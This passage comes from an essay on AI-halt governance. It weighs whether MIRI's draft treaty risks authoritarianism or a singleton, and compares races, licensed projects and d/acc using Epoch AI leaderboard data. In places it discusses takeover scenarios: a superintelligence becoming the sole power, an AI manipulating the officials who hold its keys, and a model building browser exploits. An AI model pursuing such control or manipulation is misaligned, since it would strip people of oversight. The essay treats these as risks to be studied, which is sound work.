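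Most of her essay is about the weak kind. She expects illegal labs to rent computers abroad, the least careful researchers to work for countries that haven't paused, and countries that have paused to be tempted into war against those that haven't. She doesn't develop the argument about tyranny, but refers readers to essays by Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope.

Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) describes one way controls on AI could grow. Before 2022, hardly anyone in the AI risk community demanded strict regulation right away, but a year or so later such demands were common. He expects calls for regulation to intensify as AI improves, and ideas that seem absurd now may become mainstream. A successful halt would weaken this pressure, because AI would stop improving so quickly. But the discovery of a secret project could suddenly revive it, and frightened voters might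 then accept searches and surveillance they would have refused a year earlier.

Belrose's argument is weaker against MIRI's draft than against a world government. The coalition would have no army of its own, and a tyrant could use it to rule the world only if the United States and China both cooperated. But many national governments could each misuse the halt against their own people, and the governments' independence from one another would do little to protect those people.

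Scher and colleagues address this danger under the question "Won't this plan enable authoritarianism?" They concede that governments could misuse centralised AI infrastructure and the powers to monitor training runs and track researchers. Their main defence is that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Even if that's true, it doesn't make the halt itself any safer. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. So these powers aren't new, but that will do little to reassure people who think the government has abused them.

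Most of the halt's powers have obvious other uses:

| Power | Purpose in a halt | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | Checking declared training runs | Searching medical, banking or other personal records |
| Tracking researchers | Finding banned research | Following dissidents |
| Restricting publications | Keeping dangerous methods from spreading | Suppressing criticism of the government's own AI |
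| Approving chip transfers | Preventing secret clusters | Punishing a company or country over something else |
| Challenge inspections | Finding hidden chips | Collecting military intelligence |

Something like the last of these has happened before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Scher and colleagues suggest that multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency would reduce the risk. They don't work out the details, though they planned to discuss the authoritarian threat in a later post. Multilateral control would protect the two superpowers from each other fairly well, but it would do much less for a Chinese researcher whose own government had put her on a list. American inspectors would be there to look for banned AI work and might not care what else Beijing did with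 the list.

Transparency conflicts with the use of intelligence. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a common rule that bars an agency from sharing another country's intelligence without permission, potentially even with the bodies that oversee the agency. Under such a rule, a citizen who lost her job because of a foreign tip might never learn what the evidence was.

The draft's promise of asylum to whistleblowers could help more, but its examples of what they might report all involve forbidden AI work, such as hidden chips or false declarations. Negotiators could extend the same protection to anyone who reports that officials are using the halt's powers for other purposes. This would take little extra effort and wouldn't make superintelligence any easier to build.

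How much freedom people lost would also depend on their country's laws. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay owners for chips it took, and researchers could challenge the restrictions in court. Where courts aren't independent, the same treaty would give the government more power and an international excuse for using it. Many such governments already watch whomever they like, so the treaty might change less there than the list of powers suggests.

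### Two questions and four cases

A pivotal act can be criticised as unilateral, because nobody authorised the people who carry it out, and as centralising, because those people would have enormous power. When both objections apply to a plan, it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

Bostrom gives a democratic world republic as an example of a singleton. If every country voted to join and the republic held free elections, it would be hard to find a better-authorised government. But it would have the only army on Earth, and no state could leave or resist it. Voters could replace its leaders, but nobody could displace the republic, which would collect taxes and draw borders everywhere.

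Suppose that a dictator conquers the world and takes over the republic's army, tax offices and courts. Nobody has agreed to this, and life may be much worse. By Bostrom's definition, the world is still a singleton, because the dictator has the same powers the republic had.

A treaty limited to AI chips differs from both. Its members have authorised it, though outsiders haven't. If it resembles MIRI's draft, the two strongest members can refuse its decisions, and every government keeps its army and its control of taxes and territory.

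Finally, suppose a small group secretly destroys every AI chip in the world, gives up the machine that did it and disbands. The act is entirely unilateral, but it leaves no one in charge. Governments remain independent and can start rebuilding the chip factories the next day. If the group kept the machine and no army could prevent its reuse, the group would be much closer to a singleton, even if it never used the machine again.

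| Case | Who authorised it? | Single highest decision-maker | Secure against all challengers | Controls major features of social life | Solves global coordination problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | Every country's voters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World dictatorship | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip treaty like MIRI's draft | Its members | No | No | Not at first | One, while it holds |
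| One-time destruction of chips | Nobody | No | No | No | One, until factories recover |

An arrangement can therefore have consent or lack it whether or not it is a singleton. The signatures on a treaty are a good answer to the charge that one actor is imposing its will on the members, but they don't show how much power the members have created. If every government signed a treaty that gave a chip agency an unbeatable army and forbade withdrawal, the agency would have the first two marks of a singleton with everyone's consent.

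Bostrom thought support for a singleton might grow gradually if people came to need one to solve problems such as arms races, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. He noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations, which he called the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both grew out of world wars. Fear of superintelligence could have a similar effect without a war.

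Enforcement can also be unauthorised without creating a singleton. Israel's attack on Osirak lacked authorisation, but it didn't give anyone control of the world. A halt that relied on many independent governments bombing whatever they considered dangerous would be entirely unilateral without being centralised.

Consent limits an authority's power when those who gave it can take it back. Under the draft, the United States and China could each do this, because the halt could hardly continue if either opposed it. Brazil would still be bound not to build superintelligence after leaving the treaty, so its consent would count mainly when it signed.

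### Whether a narrow remit is enough

Defenders also answer the charge of centralisation by arguing that the authority would control only AI. A body that could only limit AI training would lack the third mark of a singleton, control over major features of social life, even if nobody could overrule its decisions.

Whether AI is a major feature of social life depends on how much people rely on it. A halt would stop most large training runs, but companies, hospitals and armies could keep finding new uses for existing models. If these models eventually became as necessary as electricity, whoever could switch off the chips would have power over much of the economy, even if the treaty itself had not changed.

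Officials could also use that power in matters unrelated to AI. Suppose an official threatens to cut off a country's chips unless it makes a trade concession that would cost it 2 per cent of its income. If losing the chips would cost 1 per cent, the country can refuse. If losing them would cost 20 per cent, even a one in five chance that the official would carry out the threat makes the expected cost of refusing 4 per cent, so the country does better to give in.

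The draft makes such threats possible. Either superpower could use its veto over the Technical Body's decisions to block a chip transfer to Brazil, perhaps over a trade dispute about soybeans. The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they would also give both countries extra power over all the others.

A narrow remit also has to stay narrow, which depends largely on who interprets it. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they want to refine it so that it clearly excludes obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They drafted it broadly because researchers might otherwise look for a kind of AI it didn't cover. The definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, and the Technical Body's work can extend the list of dangerous activities. The authority would therefore help decide the limits of its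 own powers, making it less constrained than the word "chips" suggests.

Governments could prevent this by listing the halt's powers in the treaty and letting only national legislatures add to them. The powers would stay narrow, but they might soon be out of date, because better algorithms would make smaller machines dangerous while legislatures were still debating. If officials could adjust the powers themselves, the halt would keep up with the technology, but nobody signing the treaty could know how far those powers would eventually reach.

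Some limits wouldn't involve this trade-off. The treaty could require officials to give a reason connected with superintelligence whenever they refused a chip transfer or a training run. It could forbid them to use what they learned for any other purpose, and let the people affected appeal to judges whom neither superpower could appoint or dismiss alone. The authority could still respond to new dangers, but it would be harder for it to use them as an excuse. The United States and China could ignore the judges, since nobody could compel either to obey.

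## How a halt ends, and what the race would produce instead

During a halt, the United States and China would restrain each other mainly because each could carry on without the other. That might change once the halt ended. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and whoever then builds a superintelligence could become stronger than any government. Defenders of a halt answer that a race would produce the same outcome sooner, with fewer people in charge.

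### The conditions for lifting the ban

The draft's commentary suggests four conditions and leaves the details to later debate:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls keep dangerous systems from spreading and people from misusing them.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop more advanced AI, and it proceeds with caution.

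World leaders could add other conditions for ending the halt, such as a plan to deal with mass unemployment or to prevent a concentration of power. The list doesn't include public support, although the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence requires it.

The Executive Council would presumably judge whether the world had met these conditions, so either superpower could keep the ban in place by voting no.

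The alignment conditions are hard to test. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. A method could therefore work for twenty years on every model the halt allows and still fail on the first superintelligence. More of the same experiments wouldn't solve this problem, but a better theory of how AI systems form their goals might.

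In an online discussion of the draft, supporters of a rival plan objected that the ban would slow the research that is supposed to end it. They would keep developing more capable AI under tight controls, because alignment researchers learn more from experiments on such systems and could use them as assistants. A defender of the draft replied that researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it, and independent experts could check the request. This seems workable, but the body would then decide who may work with dangerous AI long before the ban ended.

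A halt could be short if AI systems solved alignment themselves. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous. People would also need good reason to trust the systems' work, or a way to get useful work from systems they didn't trust.

### One permitted project

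Outsiders can watch a "globally monitored" project, but the term doesn't specify who would give the project orders. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it together, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

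If governments set up such a consortium and it succeeds, its superintelligence might make every army useless, and the moratorium would have kept anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought's argument that the first AGI project would become a world government by default is therefore stronger here than in a race.

Bostrom writes that a superintelligent singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security. The result might therefore not look like a government.

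Governments could divide control of the project, for example by giving American and Chinese officials one key each, so that neither country could run the AI alone. This would protect against a dictator, at least until somebody stole a copy of the AI or the AI learned to manipulate the people with the keys. But it wouldn't prevent a singleton if neither country could survive a break with the project. The joint leadership would then be one agency with a careful constitution, much like the democratic world republic that Bostrom gives as an example of a singleton.

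Many people might reject even a well-run monopoly. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, held nine informal polls on Twitter in 2023. The newsletter Import AI (2023) quotes his finding that in all nine, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolise it, whether that group was a company, a government or a multinational body. His followers don't represent the general public, but the polls suggest that international ownership wouldn't reassure everyone.

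### Several licensed projects, or none

Governments could instead license several developers. Scher and colleagues list strict regulation and licensing among the approaches others have proposed, citing a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. To decide who qualifies, Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a developer go ahead only if an international body approves its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system won't cause a catastrophe. They thought this might be the ideal kind of agreement, but researchers in 2024 understood AI safety too poorly to work out the details, so Scher and Thiergart wrote mostly about limits on training runs.

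The United States and China might each license one project and inspect the other's. Each would have to confirm that the model it had tested was the one the other country was running, and then monitor every copy in use. But when Scher and Thiergart wrote, no test could reliably show that a model was safe. Without such tests, inspectors could confirm which model was running, but nobody would understand it well enough to know whether it was safe.

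More projects mean more chances of an accident. If each project has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of five does so is nearly 10 per cent. But five projects might keep one another in check, whereas the leaders of a single project might use it to seize power. If five projects would always prevent such a seizure, and both disasters are equally bad, one project is safer only when its chance of leading to a seizure is below about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but people will tend to prefer one project if they worry mostly about alignment and several if they worry mostly about tyranny.

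Licensing avoids a singleton only while the projects stay roughly level. If one pulled ahead, the licensing body would have to hold it back, which would be much easier with a company than with a superpower.

The remaining option is to keep the ban. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose work Scher and colleagues cite, wants to block AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. This would preserve the balance of power between governments for as long as it worked. But the risk of a breach would build up over the decades, and so would the power of the officials who control the chips. The world would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do.

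### Whether a race would centralise more

The defenders' claim that a race would concentrate power more than a halt depends on who would win the race. Scher and colleagues expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would be in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

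Bostrom had described the later steps two decades earlier. In his scenario, an agency makes a breakthrough in AI and gains a decisive lead. It uses its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in fields that matter for its security. Eventually no rival can challenge it, and it becomes a singleton without any treaty or vote.

The estimate of one to ten people is given without a calculation, but it is about the size of a company's board or inner circle. In remarks published by Fortune (2023), Buterin complained that OpenAI's structure had put power in an "undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people", who tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

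The few people formally in charge of a company can't do whatever they want, because they need engineers, investors, chip suppliers and the tolerance of their government. A superintelligence could weaken these checks when they mattered most, because it could do the engineers' work and wouldn't threaten to resign.

The estimate also assumes that somebody controls the superintelligence. If the catastrophe MIRI expects happened instead, no people would hold power, and the superintelligence itself might be the singleton.

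Whether racing centralises more than halting also depends on how the halt ends. Let h be the chance that the halt fails, r the chance that a failed halt leads to a singleton, and s the chance that a halt that holds eventually leads to one, including through the project that follows it. The total chance of a singleton is then (1 − h)s + hr, and defenders of a halt need this to be lower than the chance that a race leads to one.

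Suppose a race has a 50 per cent chance of producing a singleton, and h is 30 per cent. A singleton might be more likely after a failed halt than in an open race, because a secret builder would face no close competitors, so let r be 70 per cent. If the halt ends in several balanced projects and s is only 10 per cent, the total chance of a singleton is 28 per cent, and the defenders are right that a halt is safer than a race on this measure. The total rises to 84 per cent if the halt ends in a single permitted project and s is 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but because the total depends on how the halt ends, defenders can't claim the advantage for a halt and leave the fourth condition vague.

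They could still argue, as Bostrom does, that a singleton planned in advance could be fairer than one a company created by winning the race. But Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay in favour of decentralised AI, argues that no single entity should be in charge, and that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. It accepts that concentration could be the default, because the best systems need ever larger data centres that few can afford.

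### How close the competitors are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests, shows close competition between AI developers. If a race favoured one builder, that builder might already be pulling away. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but from February 2024 to June 2026 Epoch AI counted 17 successive leaders, which typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

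The count slightly exaggerates the turnover because it covers models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months. Some of the changes were also smaller than the margin of error.

The competition continued through the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). All three companies released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led Epoch's index and a separate one by the firm Artificial Analysis, where it overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

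The leader can also vary by field. After its release, Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind closed ones. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, or six on a stricter comparison. The real gap may be wider, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes don't release their best systems. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models that run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

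The frontier is much more concentrated by country than by company. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A race might therefore leave several companies nearly level but all under one government, which could take control of them.

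### Whether a small lead could become decisive

A seven-week lead matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems took over AI research, because the company with the best AI researchers would use them to build better ones before anyone else.

Even a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up, because the gap in ability is the rate of progress multiplied by the delay. Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so a competitor four months behind is about 5 points behind. If both companies advanced ten times as fast, a four-month delay would be a gap of about 47 points. That is almost the gap today between GPT-4, which scored about 126, and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. If only the leader's research sped up, the delay would grow as well.

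Progress on the index nearly doubled in pace after April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI. But the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so AI-run research may not be the cause. Progress then continued at a steady rate, whereas a runaway process would keep accelerating.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be the first departure from this line. Bogaart and colleagues note that its score is higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. It is also 8 points above Astra's score at launch, a gain that took about two months and would have taken nearly seven at the earlier rate. However, one model isn't enough to establish a new trend, and Epoch AI's scores shift slightly whenever it recalculates the index.

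Direct evidence that AI can replace researchers is mixed. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter think it nearly can. But Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs. Those tasks are only loosely related to training better AI, so the result is weak evidence against the employees' view.

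In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) argues that self-improvement would probably be too slow for one AI to pull far ahead of competitors that start close behind, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and companies can't expand their hardware quickly. Weaker AIs could also form coalitions against the strongest. But he also warns that competition among many AIs could gradually erode human values.

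The evidence so far fits a contest among a few American companies better than a trend toward one winner. But all of it comes from a time when people still directed most AI research, and the reply about small leads concerns what happens once they no longer do. Governments that waited for a clear sign of a runaway lead might see it only when it was too late to act.

### Many developers and better defences

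To avoid both a single winner and a permanent halt, Buterin proposes d/acc, which favours technologies that are defensive, decentralised and democratic. Society would speed up inventions that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that it could survive having many powerful AIs in many hands. The audio edition of *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) introduces this as a middle path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control.

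Scher and colleagues approve of better defences but don't think they are enough. In some fields attack takes fewer resources than defence, and this may be true of biological weapons. In others, defenders might win eventually but be at a disadvantage for the first few years, while hospitals and power stations were still running vulnerable software. A superintelligence might also invent new kinds of weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology or psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

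Evidence from the web browser Firefox supports both sides. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI gave access only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. That is how a defender's head start should work. But a repair can also help attackers before users install it. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used repairs that hadn't yet reached users to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues report.

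Software makers can shorten that delay, and civilisation can survive a hacked browser. Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that attackers having the advantage in one field isn't a failure by itself. That is reasonable if other defences can contain the damage, but it isn't very reassuring if the attacker is a superintelligence that can choose which field to attack.

Buterin would also supplement defence, starting with legal liability for those who cause harm with AI. If that proved too weak, he would add the global "soft pause" button that Bitcoinist describes. The most powerful AI hardware would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. Withholding them could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all such machines at once, so the signers couldn't reward one country and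 punish another. They would have less power over individual countries than the draft treaty's Council would, but somebody would still have to stop factories from producing chips without the button.
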